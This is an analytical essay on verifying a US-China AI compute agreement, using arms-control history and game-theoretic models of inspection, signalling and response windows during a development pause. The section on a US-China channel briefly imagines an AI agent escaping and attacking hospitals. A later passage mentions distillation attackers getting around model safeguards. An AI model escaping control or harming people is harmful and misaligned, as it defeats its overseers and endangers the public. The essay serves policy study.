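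Some errors would come from how research is classified. An experiment to make a model easier to monitor might also make it more capable, and a manager under pressure could call it safety research without thinking of this as a lie. Dean and Larsen admit they can't precisely define the boundary between safety and capabilities research. They also worry about companies doing relevant work on somebody else's chips, because that work wouldn't appear in the logs.

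### Why an innocent state may refuse inspectors

Even a state that has complied may resist inspections, because inspectors may learn things that would help its rivals in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would do better to use what they learn against the inspected state.

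Suppose inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a breach to deter B. If B can safely grant enough access for a 70 per cent chance, the two sides can agree on any chance of detection between 60 and 70 per cent. But if allowing more than a 50 per cent chance would make B vulnerable to attack, no arrangement satisfies both sides, even if both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

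In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether state B was complying, even if B could arm quickly and decisively. With perfect monitoring, state A would see a breach at once and could respond as well as it could without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. Their main model has no false alarms. They say a modest number wouldn't change the results much, but more would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state might comply and still be punished.

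The same problem appears in several historical cases. After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They didn't limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so a limit would have required inspecting them. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

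In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify a ban on medium-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could see. The Americans first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The eventual treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

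AI data centres are large and hard to hide, but an inspector who looked closely enough to rule out forbidden training might also learn about commercial products or military intelligence work.

A refusal to allow an inspection is weaker evidence of a breach when innocent states also have reasons to refuse. Suppose that after one alarm, state A puts the chance that state B has committed a breach at 32 per cent. A requests an inspection, and B refuses. If 90 per cent of guilty states and 10 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, the chance of a breach rises to 81 per cent. If half of innocent states would refuse because they had other secrets to protect, it rises only to 46 per cent. Coe and Vaynman think American officials read too much into Iraq's obstruction of inspectors. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared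 the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him, while many in Washington thought he was hiding weapons.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better technology could ease this problem, as it did during the Cold War, when satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos without its permission. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that AI could also make the problem worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

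The software that detects an undeclared run could also extract secrets from the same data. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could keep the data and analyse it again with better software years later, so a government would have to consider what the rival could learn later as well as now.

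Suppose weekly power readings allow A to catch 60 per cent of B's breaches. New software raises this to 80 per cent, but it can also predict when B's leading developer will finish its next model. B responds by providing only monthly totals, which reduces A's detection rate to 50 per cent, lower than before the new software. If A demands more access to make up the difference, B has even more reason to refuse.

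Domestic politics can keep this cycle going. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a seismologist's judgment. Opponents of an agreement can always demand less doubt. Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role because they think hawks can block an agreement only when states won't accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the hawks. The Threshold Test Ban fits Daley's view better in one respect, since van der Vink and Paine describe people who used technical doubts to protect nuclear testing. But the treaty's supporters eventually won ratification with closer measurements, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would suggest.

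Daley is warning about what could happen, not reporting a finding about AI agreements. Whether better monitoring puts governments off depends on whether it can separate evidence of compliance from other information, as the missile sensor did. Daley calls this "filterability" and wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley notes that this doesn't show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

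He also recommends that rivals test the equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which he thinks is far too long for AI. Joint tests could measure how often the equipment raises false alarms, giving the parties a figure to use instead of the 10 per cent assumed here.

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI sets out a working draft of a design for monitoring equipment in existing data centres and invites experts to find its faults. The version posted on the forum LessWrong, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, calls for tests to identify the usual causes of false alarms. Cankaya also proposes that the two sides agree in advance how much more the suspected party must reveal at each stage of an investigation, until they can attribute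 the alarm to a technical error or deliberate cheating.

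## What accusations and reassurances tell the other side

After an alarm, the accuser watches how its rival answers. The accused tries to work out whether the accuser wants an explanation or an excuse to leave the agreement. Neither side learns anything from behaviour that is equally likely whether its suspicion is right or wrong. A guilty government will deny a breach as readily as an innocent one, so a bare denial should leave the accuser as suspicious as before.

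In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd accepts that mistrust can prevent cooperation but argues that states can sometimes overcome it with costly signals. These are acts that an untrustworthy state would find too expensive or too risky to imitate.

### What an offer of access is worth

Letting inspectors in can be a signal of this kind. Suppose that after an alarm, A thinks B is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and asks to inspect a data centre. An innocent B would agree 90 per cent of the time, and a guilty B 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because it thinks it can hide the evidence.

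In 100 such cases, 45 innocent parties and 15 guilty ones would grant access, so if B grants it, A should raise its belief in B's innocence to 75 per cent. Only 5 innocent parties and 35 guilty ones would refuse, so if B refuses, A should lower that belief to 12.5 per cent.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a breach if innocent parties have secrets to protect. If innocent parties grant access only half the time, the probability A assigns to B's innocence should rise to 62.5 per cent after B grants access and fall only to 42 per cent after B refuses.

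The table assumes that inspectors find proof at 80 per cent of the guilty sites they enter and never accuse an innocent party.

| What B does | Chance B is innocent, if innocent parties agree 90% of the time | Chance B is innocent, if they agree 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the breach | 50% | 50% |
| Agrees to an inspection | 75% | 62.5% |
| Agrees, and inspectors find nothing | 94% | 89% |
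| Refuses | 12.5% | 42% |

A might try to get more cooperation by announcing that it will treat every refusal as a breach and resume racing. With the payoffs used earlier, a guilty B would then get 1.0 by refusing. By agreeing, it would have an 80 per cent chance of 1.0 and a 20 per cent chance of 3.2, or 1.44 on average, so it would let the inspectors in. If guilty and innocent parties both agree, A learns nothing from the agreement itself, and an inspection that finds nothing raises its belief in B's innocence only to 83 per cent. Cooperation under threat also reveals little about what a rival would do without the threat. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a similar tension in a formal model, between inducing cooperation now and building trust for later.

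### Gestures of restraint

A state can also try to reassure a rival before anyone asks, for example by switching off part of its computing power. Suppose the rival's trust is worth 10 to a trustworthy state, which wants lasting cooperation, and 6 to an untrustworthy one, which would exploit that trust once and then lose it. A gesture that means giving up 8 reassures the rival, because only the trustworthy state would make it. If the gesture means giving up only 5, both states would make it, and the rival can't tell them apart. If it means giving up 12, neither would make it.

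Kydd's main result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* is that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for instance, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack would have wanted to keep those divisions.

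The prospect of a breakout could reverse the condition. If an untrustworthy state expected to gain 20 from being trusted, because it could then build superintelligence undisturbed, it would make any gesture that a trustworthy state would, so temporarily idling chips would prove nothing. An inspection could still help, because an innocent state would lose some secrets, but a guilty one could lose the whole project.

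In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. That is encouraging, though laboratory players don't risk their country's security by trusting the wrong partner.

A proposal for mutual limits may fail to reassure a rival, because a state that only wanted to hold the rival back might propose the same limits. This gave Beijing some reason for suspicion at the first formal AI talks between the United States and China, held in Switzerland in 2024. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, discusses the talks in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) and says that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to restrict a capability as a trap. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries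 about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

### Demands made in public

The accused also has to judge whether the accuser means its threats. A government may threaten to resume training without intending to, since doing so would hurt it too. James Fearon, another political scientist, explained how a leader can make such a threat more believable by making it publicly.

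Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers "audience costs", such as lost votes, which grow as the public confrontation continues. This gives a leader who doesn't intend to fight a reason to keep quiet, so each side can treat the other's escalation as evidence that it is willing to fight.

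Suppose A's president would lose 1.3 by resuming training over a modest breach, as in the earlier example, and nothing by letting the matter drop. B then has little reason to believe a private threat to resume. But if the president makes the threat on television, and voters would punish a retreat with a loss of 1.5, resuming becomes the better choice. The public threat becomes a problem if B then explains that an engineer counted the same run twice. Voters might forgive a retreat based on new evidence, but B may not want that evidence published.

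A public demand makes A's threat more credible, but it can also make it harder for B to prove its innocence, because B's leaders may not want to be seen giving in. If the demand lowers the chance that an innocent B will admit inspectors from 90 to 50 per cent, the last column of the table applies instead of the middle one, and A learns less from B's answer.

The best-known evidence for audience costs comes from survey experiments Michael Tomz published in 2007. Americans read about a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates these costs from a model of how states behave in disputes. It finds that higher audience costs help a country stand firm and make its opponents more likely to back down. Expecting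 this advantage also encourages the country to start disputes. If the same is true of AI agreements, a government whose voters punish retreat may be quicker to accuse a rival of a breach.

Other evidence suggests that leaders have less control over audience costs than Fearon's model requires. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found larger costs when a country backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a president could increase them beforehand by displaying force. A dispute over a training run would probably come before any fighting. Political scientists who searched the crises since 1945 for audience costs found hardly any clear cases. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would be hard to back out of, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech.

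Fearon expected democracies to be better at committing themselves through public statements. But statistical work on military disputes suggests that most autocracies do about as well, at least where members of the elite can punish a leader and foreigners can see this. A Chinese leader who publicly refused an inspection could therefore find it as hard to reverse course as an American president who had publicly demanded one. The evidence supports treating a public accusation as somewhat more serious than a private one, but not relying on publicity to make a reluctant government respond.

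### Why a government may keep a breach quiet

A government that discovers a breach may tell nobody, sometimes to protect its source. If the only evidence came from an informant inside a rival's AI company, publishing it could expose the informant and end the supply of information. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found this reluctance in data on nuclear intelligence. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, got better at keeping secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. A treaty body for AI might therefore need secure rooms and vetted staff as much as inspectors. But the states supplying the intelligence would gain some influence over the agency, and everyone else would have to trust evidence they can't see.

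Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson also argue that publicity can damage an agreement even when no source is at risk. A government that learns of a rival's breach may feel threatened and breach in self-defence. Even a government that isn't threatened may conclude that compliance is less common than it thought, and that it would face less disapproval for cheating too. An enforcing state should therefore publicise a breach unless the violator would continue anyway and others would copy it.

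They compared this prediction with declassified American documents on countries that had sought nuclear weapons. In 1975 the United States concluded that South Korea was moving towards a bomb. It had enormous influence over Seoul, so officials leaked the story to newspapers, consulted potential suppliers and threatened to withhold loans. South Korea suspended the weapons programme in December 1976. The United States didn't expect Brazil to give in, but it publicised Brazil's programme too because it thought other countries were unlikely to follow Brazil's example.

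In Israel's case, by contrast, American officials believed by 1969 that the country had a nuclear weapon and that they couldn't make it disarm. They worried that Arab states would seek Soviet protection or bombs of their own, and that countries further away would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would keep its weapons secret. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that public knowledge was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States also concealed what it knew about India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq.

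The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but not that they were right, because nobody knows which countries would have sought weapons if Washington had spoken openly. The New York Times reported Israel's arsenal in 1970, so its existence was only partly secret. American officials had expected leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain to restrain other countries.

Concealment also makes silence less reassuring. Suppose other states think that a party has a 10 per cent chance of breaching in a given year, and that the monitoring state detects 90 per cent of breaches. If they know that the monitoring state publishes every breach it detects, a year without an announcement lowers their estimate to about 1 per cent, but only to about 6 per cent if they know that it hides half.

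Part of this argument matters less for an agreement between two states, since the injured state already knows about the breach. But other governments and AI companies would be watching a US-China compute limit, and some of them would be deciding whether to accept limits themselves. In the earlier example of five companies, an announcement that one had cheated could be enough to make the rest leave.

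### Asking without accusing

The United States and the Soviet Union could raise suspicions with each other privately in the Standing Consultative Commission. They created it in a *Memorandum of Understanding* of December 1972 to help carry out the ABM Treaty and the other arms agreements they had recently signed. Each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy, supported by advisers, and the commission met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either commissioner could call an extra session or send the other a message between sessions.

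The Standing Consultative Commission's mandate covered compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a commissioner could ask about something odd without claiming that it broke the rules. Its regulations kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The sides were supposed to give each other notice of topics when possible, so that neither had to improvise an answer.

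Two American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and his predecessor Sidney Graybeal, explained how the United States handled compliance questions with the Soviet Union at a secret hearing in September 1979. The government released most of the transcript that autumn in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). When American intelligence found something suspicious, officials from several agencies reviewed it, and the president decided whether to raise it. Buchheim said Soviet officials would tolerate even the word "cheating" in private but reacted badly to it in public. Graybeal thought privacy let the two sides resolve a question before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing.

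The commission's handling of some unexplained Soviet silos shows how this could work. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons banned new fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet launch sites, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet side replied that they were hardened launch-control centres. American officials kept asking questions and collecting intelligence through 1975 and 1976, concluded that the explanation was true, and closed the matter in early 1977. A president who had publicly announced a violation in 1973 would have had to retract it.

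In another case, the United States suspected that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. Moscow denied it, but the activity soon stopped. Privacy may have helped by letting Moscow change its behaviour without admitting anything.

By early 1976, the Soviet Union had failed to finish dismantling 41 old missile launchers on time. It reported the delay before American officials could complain, and promised to finish by June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until then. This delayed its own submarines, so it was better evidence of good faith than an apology. The State Department later said that Moscow had kept both promises, though the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson reported that the dismantling took until October.

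Buchheim and Graybeal had reason to praise the commission, which they had run, and they were testifying while the Senate considered a new treaty that depended on it. Their own evidence also shows its limits. The commission couldn't settle a dispute when the two sides had never agreed on the rule. The United States objected to a large new Soviet missile, the SS-19, under a definition that Moscow had refused to accept, so the two governments moved the question to their treaty negotiations. Soviet officials also insisted on raising roughly as many complaints as they received. Graybeal thought this was partly why they raised one about 177 American launchers that had been out of use since 1966.

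Secrecy left the public unable to judge the results. Senator Edmund Muskie said at the hearing that people were more likely to believe a specific charge that nobody answered than a general assurance that all was well. But the rule didn't completely silence either government. Graybeal said the negotiators had made clear that a commissioner couldn't veto an American decision to publish. The United States could therefore ask in private first and still make a public accusation later.

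The commission could also work only if governments wanted to use it. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration played down its role between 1981 and 1985, and growing public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder still. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar began in that period.

### What a US-China channel would need

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents has a narrower purpose than the Geneva commission had, though its details remain unsettled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it will let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An official could use it to report that an AI agent had escaped and was attacking hospitals. It would be less suited to asking about a suspiciously large training run, because the two countries haven't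 agreed on a limit that the run could exceed.

If the United States and China did agree on a limit, they could extend the channel to cover ambiguous conduct, but they would probably need regular meetings as well as an emergency line. Buchheim said the Geneva commission spent only a small fraction of its time on compliance questions and most of it on practical details, such as how to dismantle a launcher. Its members therefore already knew one another when an awkward issue came up. If American and Chinese officials spoke only in emergencies, even a routine query could cause alarm. Paul Triolo, the consultant who discussed the channel with VOA, expects it would need dedicated technical staff and would survive only if it protected sensitive information well enough.

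Officials would also have to be able to find answers to the questions they received. A Soviet commissioner who was asked about silos could ask the Soviet military, which had built them. A Chinese or American official would often have to ask a private company, which is why Triolo wants domestic reporting rules in place first. The channel would need to be open to Chinese complaints too. Judging by the talks in Switzerland, Chinese officials would want to discuss export controls, and American officials might have to listen to grievances they considered irrelevant.

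The hardest requirement to meet is a way to check what the other side says. The United States could believe the explanation for the silos because it kept collecting intelligence about the sites, but satellite pictures wouldn't settle a question about a training run. That would take more than a written reply, such as an inspection of the logs or a visit to the site. Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on what the suspected party must reveal, which could give an innocent party with secrets less reason to refuse to cooperate.

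## Whether there is time to respond

A query, a reply and a visit to a data centre could take weeks, and the violator can keep training in the meantime. The other side has to respond before the breach gives the violator a decisive advantage, a period called the response window. In a working paper of November 2026, Gan tries to calculate how long this window lasts during a pause in AI development. In the model, the window gets shorter even while both countries comply, so monitoring that is good enough in the first year may be too weak in the third.

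### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower, roughly representing the United States and China. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. The follower also picks up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows, and hardly at all once the follower has nearly caught up.

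Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace with the leader. If one unit is a month's progress at that pace, the gap is six units. In a simplified version of the model, the follower gains about 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at a constant speed, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Once the gap has halved, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month, and the follower's total speed has dropped to 0.6. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and needs more than eight for the second.

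The general formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*. Here *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 13 per cent in this example.

Gan assumes the 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lag, taking both from the AI Futures Project, and then works out how much the follower must rely on diffusion for both figures to hold. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That share depends heavily on the lag. By the simplified formula, diffusion would account for 94 per cent of progress if the follower were four months behind and still took 12 months to catch up, and 58 per cent if it were eight months behind.

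On these assumptions, the leader could pause alone for up to 12 months and keep its lead. If it spent the time on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80 per cent in a full-speed race to 29 per cent. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower it only slightly more, to 27 per cent. An agreement matters more for a longer pause, because the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for that long. A joint pause of 24 months would lower the risk to 7 per cent.

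### The agreement game

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would sign such an agreement and keep to it. The game has these steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring before anything else happens.
3. Each country chooses whether to pause or advance in secret, without seeing the other's choice. A country that starts to advance can't change its mind.
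4. If only one country advances, the monitoring may produce a finding, which is always true and always public. More monitoring makes an early finding more likely.
5. If the finding comes within the response window, the compliant country chooses between restarting its own programme and continuing to wait. After that, the breakout has succeeded.

The payoffs, from the table near the beginning, are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

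The threat to restart is credible only if restarting is better than waiting. Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for strategic control, which two racing countries would share equally. The chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if both countries race and 20 per cent if only one advances. A country that restarts after a rival's breach has a 60 per cent chance of surviving with half the control, which is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. It also spends 0.6 more on development and adds 20 percentage points to the risk of losing its survival value of 1, a combined loss of 0.8. Restarting therefore leaves it 0.4 better off than waiting.

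The monitoring must also be strong enough to deter a breakout and cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. If *m* is the average number of findings a month when one country is cheating, cooperation is possible when some *m* satisfies

*ξ*/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ (C − R)/*η*.

The window *w* is in months, and *η*, which Gan sets at 27, is the cost of each unit of monitoring. *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is and equals ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], where T, C and R stand for breakout, mutual restraint and racing, as before. If the two countries differ, the condition has to hold for both. Even then, each country will race if it expects the other to.

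An undetected breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more. A would-be cheat therefore does no better by cheating if its chance of escaping detection is 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent, so a 32 per cent chance of detection within the window is enough to deter it. A lower chance was enough in the repeated game discussed earlier, because cheating there put many future rounds at risk.

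A 32 per cent chance of a finding within a 12-month window requires a rate of 0.032 findings a month, so the first finding would take 31 months on average. That much monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 each gains from the agreement, so both would sign.

A breakout at this level of monitoring would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The monitoring works by making a calculating government indifferent between cheating and complying, so it gives little protection against one that miscalculates or likes taking risks. Reducing the success rate to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

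### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country builds a more capable AI, but factories keep making chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years begins with the same AI as one that cheats on the first day, but with four times the research capacity. Diffusion does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters.

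| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring to each country | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain is used up in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The gap between their AI systems is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would see no reason to worry.

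A fixed deadline for detecting cheats can therefore be short enough when an agreement begins but too long later. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect any secret programme within ten months. A follower that started one on the first day would still be behind the leader after ten months, but a follower that started in month 12 would overtake the leader after 8.61 months.

The window also has to cover the time the leader needs to restart its programme. If restarting takes one month, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows five days for an explanation and one day to open a site after the council approves an inspection. The leader could still respond in time after those delays, but it might not if the council took two months to decide whether to approve the inspection.

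In this model, a scheduled end to the pause discourages cheating, whereas in a repeated game a known last round can undo cooperation from the start. A follower gains nothing by cheating if the leader will resume before the follower can catch up. If the pause lasted less than 12 months, this follower couldn't overtake the leader even without monitoring. Two countries could therefore agree on a short pause, though that would leave less time for safety research.

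### What changes the date

The end date varies a great deal with the inputs. In every case below the planned pause is 36 months.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
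| Leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's computing power and no diffusion | Never possible |
| Equal rivals, if a breakout needs 6 months of full-speed progress to be decisive | Never possible |
| Equal rivals, if it needs 12 months of full-speed progress | 12.4 |

With cheaper monitoring, the schedule sets the limit of 31.8 months. After that point, the pause will end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

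Rivals closer in computing power have less time to respond. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and all of its progress speeds up as it gets more chips. If it had the leader's computing power but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times the baseline level of monitoring, which neither country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by the model's formula it would last only about five months.

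Two countries with equally capable AI have no gap to close, so either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. The time the other has to respond then depends on how large a decisive lead is. If six months of full-speed progress is enough to create one, an agreement can't start. This counts against the hope that parity will make restraint easier, although an equal rival may have reasons to sign that the model leaves out.

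Matched safety research extends the agreement by making cooperation more valuable. In the baseline, the follower learns how to make AI safe at half the leader's rate. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's rate, the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the risk under cooperation in the game, which falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, raising the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so they can manage with a window of 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if the extra term raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

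### When a race looks too dangerous to resume

The game assumes a 40 per cent race risk, half the 80 per cent in Gan's own simulation of a race. If governments believed the higher figure, the agreement would at first be impossible to enforce. The injured country would have only a 20 per cent chance of surviving a race, so half the control would be worth 0.4 to it. Restarting would reduce its payoff by 0.6 through development alone. It would do better to let its rival go ahead, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fear of retaliation.

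With the other baseline values unchanged, the threat to restart stops being credible once the race risk exceeds about 53 per cent. A president who told the public that racing would probably kill everyone would therefore undermine that threat. Scher and colleagues' treaty avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the threat.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. In the simulation, the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. The countries would somehow have to get through the first six months without a credible threat to hold them to the agreement.

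Lower risk doesn't solve the problem either. If full-speed development by the leader carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a race would carry a 28 per cent chance, and the threat to restart would be credible from the start. But avoiding the race would also be worth less, so the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately at the baseline cost, and after about five months at half that cost. An agreement that relies only on the threat to restart can therefore work only if governments fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would refuse to race.

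### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also invented, although it affects the date more than almost anything else. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is much more optimistic about that cost. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the equipment to verify Plan A might add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. That figure can't be converted directly into the model's units, but monitoring in the baseline uses up more than half of what each country gains from the agreement. If Kokotajlo is even roughly right, the agreement could last much longer than 18.9 months.

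The game also makes monitoring look better than it would be. Every finding is true, so more monitoring never produces a false alarm. The cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Adding either problem would make an agreement harder to sustain. Letting countries renew the agreement repeatedly could make it easier to sustain, because each country would have more future cooperation to lose.

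A more serious problem is that the model treats losing the lead as decisive, although in its own calibration it isn't. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to learn from. Its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered. The 18.9 months therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

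If finishing first did matter, the leader would be the country to worry about. In the baseline, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a cheating leader, even though the leader's chip stock also grows during the pause. By Gan's formula, if a leader's breakout had to cover the full 18 months of development to be decisive, monitoring could deter it until month 22.8. If 12 months of progress were enough, monitoring could deter it only until month 12.4. The agreement therefore has a time limit even when the follower poses no threat, which makes the shrinking window more believable than any particular date.

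The benefits of a long pause depend on another strong assumption, that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause rises from 7 to 79 per cent, because the follower still builds equally dangerous AI, with less knowledge of how to make it safe.

### How far behind China is

The six-month lag agrees with recent estimates. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, put Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. It relied mainly on Epoch AI, a research group that compares models by their public release dates. The article suggests adding about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

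ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones without the advantages of following. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The estimate draws on work by IFP, which reasoned that American developers' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a 13-month lead and that distillation removes about half of that lead.

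This supports Gan's view that a follower slows down when it has nobody to follow, but it also suggests that the baseline follower is too weak. That follower does research at 13 per cent of the leader's pace, which under the square-root rule corresponds to 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. The newsletter's figure of one-sixteenth, or about 6 per cent, would raise its pace to a quarter of the leader's. The paper includes a similar case, in which the follower works at 27 per cent of the leader's pace. At the start of the pause, that follower would need 9.1 months to catch up, and cooperation lasts until month 8.0. Using the newsletter's figure for computing power would therefore shorten the agreement by more than half. The extra two months of lead would lengthen it again, but neither source calculates by how much.

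American companies might also lengthen the window by making their models harder to copy. In the catch-up model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards have cut the data harvested through distillation by 90 to 99 per cent, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning better than its actions. A developer who uses an American model to write software can still see the code and the steps the model took, and can train another model on them.

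According to the newsletter, the United States could probably slow down without an agreement and stay ahead, though with a smaller lead. That is compatible with a 12-month pause by the leader alone, but it doesn't show that the United States could stop for several years.

### What a hidden project could achieve

The cheating follower in Gan's model secretly runs its entire normal programme. Under an agreement like Plan A, inspectors would be watching most of its chips, so a secret project could use only the chips they had missed.

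The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would be too small to win. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the group's blog quotes the scenario as giving a covert Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough.

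In a follow-up post to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* that suggests further research, one of the authors calls the modelling of covert projects a best guess and says the team had different intuitions about it. The post estimates that AI progress would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 8 times.

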